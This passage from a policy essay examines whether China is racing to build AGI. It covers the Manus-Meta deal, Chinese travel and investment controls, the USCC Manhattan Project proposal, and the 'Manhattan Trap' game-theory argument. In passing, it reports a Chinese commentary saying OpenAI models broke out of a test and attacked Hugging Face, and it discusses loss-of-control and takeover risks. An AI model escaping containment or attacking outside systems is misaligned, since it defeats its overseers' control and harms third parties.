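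An institute's ambition to build AGI doesn't show that the state shares it. Hannas and colleagues say the national government does, citing DeepSeek's description of itself and one of CSET's own earlier studies of Chinese research. But governments fund many scientists whose ambitions they don't share. Zhu received grants from American defence agencies during his years in California, about $30 million according to a Newsweek report that the study cites, but this doesn't prove that the Pentagon was building AGI. Institutes also have a reason to advertise large ambitions, because they compete for staff and grants.

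The documented funding is small. The study gives no budget for either Wuhan institute or for the simulator. It treats a 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation of state backing, but the passage it quotes calls for realistic simulations in general and doesn't mention Wuhan. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the foundation's 2018 AI grants at $32 million.

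Computing capacity gives another clue to the scale. The Wuhan centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had 400 petaflops, or 0.4 exaflops, in September 2024:

- Wuhan AI Computing Center: 0.4 ÷ 2,185 exaflops nationally ≈ 0.02 percent.

The national figure is for June 2026, so the share in 2024 was higher, but it was still tiny. About 300 companies were also using the centre. Hannas and colleagues might answer that the embodied route needs less computing, since Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". If Zhu is right, a modest budget could produce AGI, and analysts could infer much less from the lack of a large one. So far nobody has built anything close to AGI this way.

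The study does show that China supports several routes to general AI at once. The Manhattan Project also backed several methods, but under one command. The Wuhan groups came together at a joint forum in October 2024, which is a much looser arrangement.

### What company founders want

Chinese founders talk about AGI more openly than Chinese officials do. Eddie Wu called it Alibaba's "ultimate goal" in early 2025, when the company pledged more than 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI. He defined AGI as a system that can do more than 80 percent of what people can. He reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of the world's GDP. Later that year he laid out a plan to go beyond AGI to superintelligence.

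The pledge comes to about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon spent on capital projects in 2024. It is still a serious commitment. ChinaTalk's Believer notes that Alibaba invested less than the pledge's total in the decade from 2015 to 2024. Wu also had a commercial reason to speak as he did, because a company that rents out computing power benefits when customers and shareholders expect demand to grow enormously.

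Others share his ambition. Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026), Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI systems that improve themselves, an effort he named the "Touch High Project". Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was more doubtful and said nobody yet knew how to reach AGI.

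In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not superintelligence. He also reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improvement as "a very plain idea". It's hard to see why a company that takes self-improving AI seriously would expect it to stop at the human level. Chinese founders may believe progress will be slow, or they may just consider "AGI" the safer word to use in public.

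None of these people speaks for the government, but officials do sometimes push them. When Anthropic, an American AI laboratory, released a model called Mythos in 2026 that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.AI said it had done so. This comes closer to a state-directed race than anything in the plans, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before it happened. But Beijing wanted one dangerous capability that a rival already had. A government might demand that for its own defence without caring about AGI, and officials left the work to companies.

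### Calls to mobilise

President Xi has often praised the mobilisation behind "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and he has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. ChinaTalk found that by early 2025 he had not turned this praise into a push for AGI, and that nobody was using the whole-nation system to pool AI resources. Since then his government has set up a similar programme for chipmaking machines, so he has probably considered one for AGI too.

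The fullest recent statement from a senior official is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and of rivalry among major powers. He says China must use its ability to mobilise resources nationwide. People who believe there is an AI race can fairly cite both statements.

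In the same sentence as his call for mobilisation, Chen asks for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". He wants officials to use AI to improve people's lives and address problems in education and healthcare. He also lists six kinds of risk, starting with the danger that hostile forces will use AI to spread rumours and undermine Communist Party rule. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that he sees the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and foreign threats. The New Indian Express reports that he doesn't mention any threat to human existence. He also doesn't say that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, though this would have been an obvious place to say so if he believed it.

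In an essay of June 2026, Yang Jianlei supports mobilisation but doesn't want what American laboratories are trying to build. He values the whole-nation system because it can support long and risky research and prevent wasteful duplication. But he regards AI as a tool of production that extends human abilities, and he says that people don't want to create a separate "mind". He hopes China will give up the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. The essay gives one scholar's view, though a party journal published it.

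Speeches are weak evidence in either direction. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Skeptic quotes this as evidence against a race, and the Believer dismisses it as diplomacy. The Believer's objection is reasonable, because Ding also oversees the strategy behind the secret lithography project. Analysts who discount his reassurance for that reason should also discount the slogans about mobilisation.

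### Superintelligence in official language

Chinese officials talked far more about very powerful AI in the second half of 2026. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Days later the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"), a commentary on how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The commentary treats loss of control as a real risk and blames America's market-driven approach, but insists that China must not respond by refusing to develop AI.

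In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models, but Beijing refused. A foreign ministry spokesman called such appeals "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic for holding back a rival, according to the report in Mint. Beijing had simpler reasons to refuse than a race to AGI. Amodei also wanted to keep American chip controls, so China would have been agreeing to stay behind. Chinese leaders are also sensitive about earlier technological revolutions that China missed, according to analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026). Some engineers at Chinese laboratories told the Journal that the apocalypse seemed remote when they were still months behind.

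The vocabulary became more confusing later that month, when the Trump administration began calling all AI "Super Intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the U.S. formulation", as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. The ministry was being polite about an American label, and its reply doesn't mean that China had adopted superintelligence as a goal.

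An article in *Qiushi* on 16 November is much more significant. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published under the name Qing Yuan, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Some readers take the article as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

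ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked in 2025 that nobody in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, was "feeling the AGI". That claim is harder to defend now. China's internet regulator had already warned that year that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. People who write such warnings evidently think such machines are possible, but that doesn't show they want to build them first, and fear of losing control could equally make a government more careful. Qing Yuan recommends international rules and better tools for spotting risks, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

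Three days after the article appeared, Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the regional summit alongside their meeting, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence". Xi has preferred to talk about open-source models and help for poorer countries. He may believe in sharing, but open models also suit a country that is trying to catch up and wants others to depend on its technology.

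Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear is no reason to restrict it, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian news report from around the start of December 2026. He would limit only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Regulators who followed that advice would have to look closely at self-improving AI, including Z.AI's. Gao wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong", so he doesn't think human-level machines are a fantasy.

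As of December 2026, the evidence indicates that Beijing is competing with the United States in AI and won't accept a pause, but it doesn't establish the claim, common in Washington, that Beijing is aiming at AGI. The government supports some AGI research, and its officials increasingly take the possibility of AGI seriously. But its only firm published targets are for spreading AI through the economy, and the people in China who have clearly committed themselves to AGI are mostly company founders and a few scientists. An order to pool the leading laboratories' chips, or a budget line for AGI in the tens of billions of yuan, would be good reason to reconsider.

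Beijing's support for AGI partly matches one of the six features, state funding, though the amounts appear to be very small. AI Plus is a much larger national effort, but it has no single product or command, and the government publicizes it as widely as it can.

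## Manus and Beijing's control over private AI companies

Most of the people in China committed to AGI run private companies. Beijing could therefore run a crash programme without its own laboratory if it could tell those companies what to research. The best-documented recent test of its power over them is Manus, a start-up that left China and sold itself to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Chinese officials undid the sale months after Meta announced it, but there are no reports that they then took over the company or told it what to build.

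### Leaving China

Manus makes an AI agent that can write code, research a market or prepare a budget. The agent runs on Western language models, and Manus doesn't train its own, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. The fullest chronology of the case, by a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal guide publisher Chambers, traces the early version to engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022. Manus released the agent in March 2025 and raised $75 million that spring in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. The US Treasury investigated that investment, according to *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, a December 2026 column in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

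In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, and it shut its Chinese offices in July. Crellin says the parent company was re-incorporated there, but its Singapore registration number begins with 2023. This fits the Chambers account that the founders set up the Singapore company about two years before the move. The 2025 move mainly changed where people worked. It helped Manus get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

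Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025 and promised there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership". The companies never disclosed the price. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* cites a Reuters estimate of about $2 billion and earlier reports of between $2 billion and $3 billion.

### How Beijing reached a Singapore company

Ten days after the announcement, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment, among others. On 27 April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the decision in a single sentence, without reasons. According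 to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), it was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI under review rules dating from 2021.

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The Chambers analysis reconstructs how Chinese law could apply:

1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly".
2. Engineers in Beijing had developed the product, and in early 2025 its founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of the Beijing company. Officials banned the purchase of the "Manus project", a term wide enough to cover the technology and the team as well as the Singapore company's shares.
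3. The review rules apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in fields such as key technologies or important internet services.
4. If officials find a threat to national security, they prohibit the deal. If it has already gone through, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position.
5. Companies can't appeal against the decision, either to the government or in court.

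The other laws that the commerce ministry mentioned may have been harder to use. China restricts exports of some AI technology, such as speech recognition, but the relevant restriction covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Officials never explained their decision, so this is one lawyer's reconstruction, and companies can't know how strong a link to China is enough for Beijing to intervene.

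The order surprised people outside the negotiations, but it probably followed failed talks. The review rules let companies explain themselves, change a deal or accept conditions. Before the ban, the two sides had discussed concessions, including the founders' departure, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*.

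### The founders and the buyback

In March officials had already called the founders, chief executive Xiao and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). Asked about the bans, a foreign ministry spokesman referred reporters to "the competent Chinese authorities", according to Global Times' *China conducts reviews of foreign investment in accordance with laws and regulations* (2026).

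The sale was hard to undo because Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own systems and the investors had been paid. Officials gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data and told staff to phase it out (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). The founders were then seeking $1 billion towards a buyback. A group including the earlier investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) eventually bought the shares back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

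Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September under its founders. Regulators had told the company that its business would not suffer after it left Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. The regulators seem to have kept their word. Both founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore that month, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. In October Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion, twice Meta's price.

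As of early December, Manus still ran its overseas business from Singapore, where it had more than 100 employees, and had a presence in Japan and San Francisco. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that it is also building a team for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model developers. UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* reports that Xiao has registered a new AI software company in Beijing that he owns outright. The return to China may be a quiet concession to Beijing, or Manus may just want a share of a large market. Manus hasn't disclosed its ownership since the buyback or how it divided the intellectual property with Meta, so there may be terms that aren't public. The public information suggests that Beijing wanted to prevent American ownership of Manus and was content to leave the business to its founders.

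### Keeping people and assets at home

Chinese officials had begun to restrict AI researchers' movements before the Manus case. In 2025 they advised leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some engineers at private companies had to report their travel plans. By May 2026 selected people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by how important they are to the country, not just by rank or employer. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives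 the number of people affected.

A published regulation that took effect on 15 September is narrower. It lets ministries impose exit bans on Chinese citizens who have broken rules on export control or technology transfer and may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan explain that a person's job or employer isn't sufficient grounds for a ban. However, the bans have no fixed time limit, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, also warns in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security vaguely. Timewell (2026), a column from a Japanese company, found no reported use of the new power by 6 November.

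The approval list apparently covers people who haven't broken any rule, so officials must be relying on other powers or on the companies' unwillingness to refuse. The Manus founders' bans also came six months before the regulation. Anyone who read only the published rules would underestimate how far the state can restrict travel.

Beijing has also made it harder to move a company's assets abroad. The State Council approved rules on overseas investment on 17 April, ten days before the Manus order, according to Reed Smith (2026), so officials were writing them while the case was under review. The rules took effect on 1 July. The Jerusalem Post explains that they let the State Council review asset transfers that may affect national security and let it order investors to sell shares. They don't specify which transfers it would ban.

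Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the Manus decision didn't stop AI companies from going abroad. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, drew a harsher lesson for founders: "if you start in China, you stay in China" (quoted in International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). Clark exaggerates, since Manus is still in Singapore, but a founder who hopes to sell to an American company should take his warning seriously.

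### Testing models before release

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers a service capable of influencing public opinion has to assess its safety and file it with the internet regulator before release. Officials can test the model and send it back for changes, so in practice the filing works much like a licence. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after it was approved.

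Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company must test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones, so a developer can't pass by making a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

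The measures exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a far more capable system, or try to build AGI, without filing anything under these rules until it offers the system to the Chinese public. Manus will probably have to comply with the measures now that it plans products for the Chinese market, which may be one reason it is working with Chinese model developers.

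### Party committees and special shares

The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and company law requires businesses to provide the conditions for its activities. The Party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major matters, while in a private company it has the weaker formal role of promoting Party policy, organising members and seeing that the company obeys the law. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, has had a Party committee since 2017. Such a committee gives officials a channel into the company, and a manager who is also a Party member may find it hard to refuse a request. But nearly every large Chinese company has a committee, whatever its industry, and having one doesn't show that the committee chooses research projects.

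The state also buys small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The board seat matters more than the shares, because an ordinary investor with 1 percent would have almost no influence. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese video and news services, which suggests the state mainly wanted influence over content. The national AI fund's voting stake in DeepSeek would be comparable only if it carried a similar right.

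### Informal instructions

Regulators often tell companies what they want without publishing a rule, as with the guidance that steered state-linked data centres away from Nvidia's chips. A company that depends on the same officials for licences, land or permission to list its shares has good reason to comply.

Chinese companies that want to list abroad must first file with the securities regulator, so officials can block a listing by leaving the application pending. Lianhe Zaobao relays a report that the authorities may no longer approve foreign listings by "red-chip" companies, which do business in China through a holding company elsewhere. Manus had reportedly considered listing in Hong Kong but has not gone further. One line in a newspaper column is weak evidence of a policy change, but if the report is right, Beijing has closed one of the main ways for foreign investors to cash out, without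 announcing a ban.

The same preference for keeping technology at home affects deals between foreign companies. Chinese authorities recently blocked Japan's SoftBank from buying the robotics business of Switzerland's ABB for $5.4 billion because the deal included operations in China. The companies are considering leaving those operations out of the sale.

### Stopping companies and steering them

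Nearly all of these powers let officials block things, such as a sale, a trip, a listing or the release of a chatbot. To run a Manhattan Project through private companies, officials would also have to set a research goal, assign people and chips to it, and make rival laboratories share their results. The closest known example of such direction is Beijing's pressure on companies to match Anthropic's Mythos, but that concerned only one capability.

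Beijing may well have more influence than its formal powers suggest. Founders know that officials can keep them and perhaps their families in the country, and vague rules encourage them to avoid anything officials might object to. If a company guesses what Beijing wants and does it, there is no order for outsiders to find. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may respond to the travel limits by going abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. The limits would then have changed the behavior of people to whom officials never applied them.

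But this argument doesn't imply a race for AGI. Beijing has publicly said it wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, running on Chinese chips where possible, so a company trying to please officials would concentrate on that. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have instead made AGI their aim. Manus also shows that founders can misjudge Beijing or decide to risk displeasing it.

Chinese laboratories also compete too fiercely to look like branches of one programme. They hire away each other's researchers and undercut each other's prices. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own models by 97 percent. Yu calls this mix of state planning and competition "managed pluralism". Beijing could use its hold over founders to demand more of them, but so far it has mostly used it to keep people, technology and companies from leaving China.

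The Manus case does not fully show any of the six features, since investors paid for the buyback and the founders run the company. The travel limits slightly resemble the last feature because they keep scarce experts within the state's reach, but those experts still work for competing companies.

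## The American proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

Beijing has used its power over AI companies mainly to keep them in China. The best-known proposal for a government to direct companies towards AGI came from Washington, where the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress in November 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, can only advise.

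### What the commission asked for

In USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed two specific measures:

- Multiyear contracts. The executive branch would get broad authority, and the money, to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, which gives a company little reason to build a data centre for the government.
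- A "DX" rating. The defence secretary would give AI equipment the higher of the two grades in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. This is the modern counterpart of the Manhattan Project's AAA rating.

The rating would have had less force than AAA did. The same chapter notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and American priority rules don't apply to factories in Taiwan.

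The commission didn't propose a budget or a director, or say who would own the result. The government could have followed its advice by hiring companies on the terms it gave DuPont, under which the government kept the plant and the patents, or by paying companies and letting them keep everything.

The goal was also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these are different standards. The second is close to superintelligence, so a contractor could meet the first and still be years from the second.

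The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, lists this proposal first among its ten key recommendations. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional considers the commission well respected in Washington and joked that the proposal lit up every AI policy researcher's phone at once.

### The evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations.

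The chapter contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but none of it concerns AGI in particular. The commissioners cite the 2017 plan, an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment since 2014, and a target of raising national computing capacity by half between 2023 and 2025. But they judge China's record in AI to be "mixed" and put the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing and models. They also think China is unlikely to catch up in high-end AI chips at scale by itself with current technology.

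The commission may have had better evidence that it couldn't publish, since it received classified briefings and put some of what it learned in a classified annex. But in its 2025 recommendations, it openly stated a presumption that China was "actively racing" to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its best work. The published AGI recommendation contains no such statement.

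### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The idea had been circulating in Washington for months. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought rapid progress and Chinese spying would alarm officials, who would decide that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

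Aschenbrenner imagined the laboratories joining a government project more or less voluntarily, under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than the government seizing them. His forecast is therefore compatible with private ownership, like the commission's proposal. But he was mostly predicting what a frightened government would do, while the commission wanted Congress to act before that point.

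His deadline hasn't passed, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong. By December 2026 officials had become much more worried about AI, but the laboratories were still separate and competing.

### What Congress did

Congress has neither established nor funded the programme. The closest measure it has passed is a provision in the defence authorisation act for 2026 that required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and recommend policy. The executive branch started the Genesis Mission, but that is a programme for scientific research.

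The commission seems to have dropped the idea. USCC's *Recommendations* lists ten key proposals for 2025, and the nine published ones don't include an AGI project. The tenth, which is classified, concerns competition in advanced technology and may include one. The published proposals do set national goals with deadlines, but for quantum technology and biotechnology.

*Two Loops* (2026), a USCC research paper, argues that Chinese companies can use open models, which need less computing, to collect data from factories and build an advantage in industry. American limits on training compute might not prevent this. If this is the main danger, getting to AGI first would be an indirect way to address it.

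### The Manhattan Trap

The most systematic objection comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence for the sake of argument, then try to show that the same assumptions make racing a mistake. There are two:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To do this it would have to arrive in a sudden leap, or rivals could keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.
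2. Governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

From these assumptions they derive three dangers. The first is war. If China believes that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it has good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. Washington could avoid this only if Beijing didn't understand the stakes, which contradicts the second assumption; didn't know about the project, which is unlikely because huge data centres are hard to hide; or thought it could win, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because a China that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

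The second danger is that the developers lose control of the system. This would be catastrophic if the system could defeat every army, and a sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The third is that the few people in charge of the AGI could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

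Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma". Each would most like both to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. The table shows their illustrative payoffs. (They seem to have printed the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, their table would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text.)

| | China holds back | China races |
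|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. The expected payoffs for the United States are:

- Hold back: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*
- Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say an agreement could work even with inspections that are far from perfect.

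### Testing the weakest premise

The weakest premise is that both governments would rather hold back together than win. Katzke and Futerman think a "non-negligible" chance of disaster guarantees this preference, but the risk also has to outweigh what a government expects to gain by winning. Whether it does depends heavily on how likely loss of control is, and they take no position on that.

People who favour a race think being left behind would be a catastrophe, so a payoff of 0 for it is much too mild for them. If that payoff is −100 and the others stay the same, the United States should hold back only when it is at least 93 percent sure that China will too. If the payoff from a race is also −100, holding back is better whenever there is any chance that China will do the same. The case for restraint therefore depends on how bad a race is compared with being left behind.

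In an example from the paper, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. They regard the two outcomes as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would then build superintelligence. Restraint would be the better choice only if Washington were more than 90 percent sure that China was holding back, or more than 99 percent sure if it put the risk of losing control at 1 percent. The example leaves out the danger of war, which would make racing look worse, but it still suggests that inspections would have to be very good.

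The danger to democracy probably wouldn't deter Beijing, where one party already holds power, and it might not deter the American officials who expected to control the superintelligence. Inspections could also become harder. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their confidence depends on superintelligence needing enormous data centres, and that they would be less confident if methods became more efficient or training were spread over many sites.

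Katzke and Futerman's argument is much stronger as an objection to a confident call to race than as a prediction that a treaty would hold. Anyone who says superintelligence would bring military dominance has to explain why a nuclear-armed rival would allow it. Supporters could reply that AGI's benefits would come more gradually, through the economy. But other countries could then keep up by adopting it, as they point out, and there would be much less reason for a crash programme to build it first.

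### Would a declared project provoke China?

Lovely argues that a declared American project could start the race Washington fears, by persuading Chinese leaders who hadn't been pursuing AGI that they had to. He compares the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped justify a large military build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

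The commission's own chapter supports part of this argument by showing that Beijing reacts to what Americans do. American export controls and China's AI ambitions pushed the Chinese chip industry to develop faster and spend more. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators called this a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council published its AI plan two months later.

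But American companies may provoke China even if Congress does nothing. AlphaGo was a private company's product, and so was Mythos, the Anthropic model that led Beijing to put pressure on Chinese companies in 2026. A declared project would probably still provoke China more, because Chinese leaders can see a commercial product as business but would find it hard to see a Pentagon-backed race for AGI that way. The recommendation alone doesn't appear to have had this effect, since Beijing still has no known AGI programme two years later. That is weak evidence, though, of how Beijing would respond to a project that Congress had funded.

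### Cost, law and the government's abilities

Other objections concern whether Washington could carry out such a project, especially if it meant nationalising the laboratories. Money is the first difficulty. A programme at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $127 billion a year, while the leading American companies plan to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026. To replace that spending, Congress would have to find:

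- $725 billion ÷ $31.8 trillion ≈ 2.3 percent of GDP, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

The law is another obstacle. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover, but the government would then have to buy some of the most valuable companies in the world. The government also has few people who can train a frontier model. The companies' researchers could resign, and many would probably dislike the secrecy or the pay.

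These are strong arguments against nationalisation, but neither the commission nor Aschenbrenner proposed it. The government could rely on contractors again, as it did in the Manhattan Project, and would then need only enough money to direct part of the industry. It is harder to explain why companies with so much private money would accept the government's orders, as DuPont did in wartime.

### What supporters say

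Supporters of a government-led project give three main reasons for it:

- Security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites RAND's scale of five security levels and says that no AI company then met the third, which means that none could be expected to stop organised criminals, let alone a foreign state. A project could do the most sensitive training at a few heavily guarded sites.
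- Safety. Rival companies have reason to cut corners. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project with a comfortable lead could spend some of that lead on making its systems safe.
- Speed. A project could pool chips that are now divided among competitors. Berg and Ho's estimate of a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of 2027 depends on this.

The security argument is the most convincing, although even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman add that gathering the work in one place would give an enemy a single target. The safety argument works only if the American lead is real and the government is willing to give up some of it, which is hard to reconcile with a programme whose stated purpose is to race. The speed argument has weakened as private spending has grown, and a priority rating only moves chips between buyers without increasing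 the supply.

Belfield instead wants a project that would bring companies together with the United States and its allies, start with a pilot, gradually absorb rival efforts and eventually reach agreements with adversaries. He thinks this would be safer and less hostile than a project run by one country or one company. It would address some of Lovely's worries, but it would take years to negotiate, so it doesn't suit anyone who thinks AGI is close.

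### Biden, Trump and the race

President Joe Biden's administration wanted to stay ahead of China but did not make AGI the goal. It restricted chip exports, subsidised American chip factories and required companies to tell the government about very large training runs. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies. Katzke and Futerman found in December 2024 that this was still the dominant view in Washington, and that the idea of racing to superintelligence had barely affected policy. The administration also kept talking to Beijing, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

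President Donald Trump talks about a race much more often. He revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*. Axios (2025) had already described a bipartisan desire to beat China and little interest in regulating AI companies. The White House plan called for faster permits for data centres and for exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies. On this view, the winner is the country that has the largest AI industry and whose technology the rest of the world uses. A country can win that race without building AGI, and the race has no obvious end.

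In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. This was a clear refusal to slow down, but letting companies go as fast as they like doesn't direct them towards a goal. Removing limits also takes almost no government resources, whereas the Manhattan Project took money, land and workers from other uses in the middle of a war.

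### Selling chips to the rival

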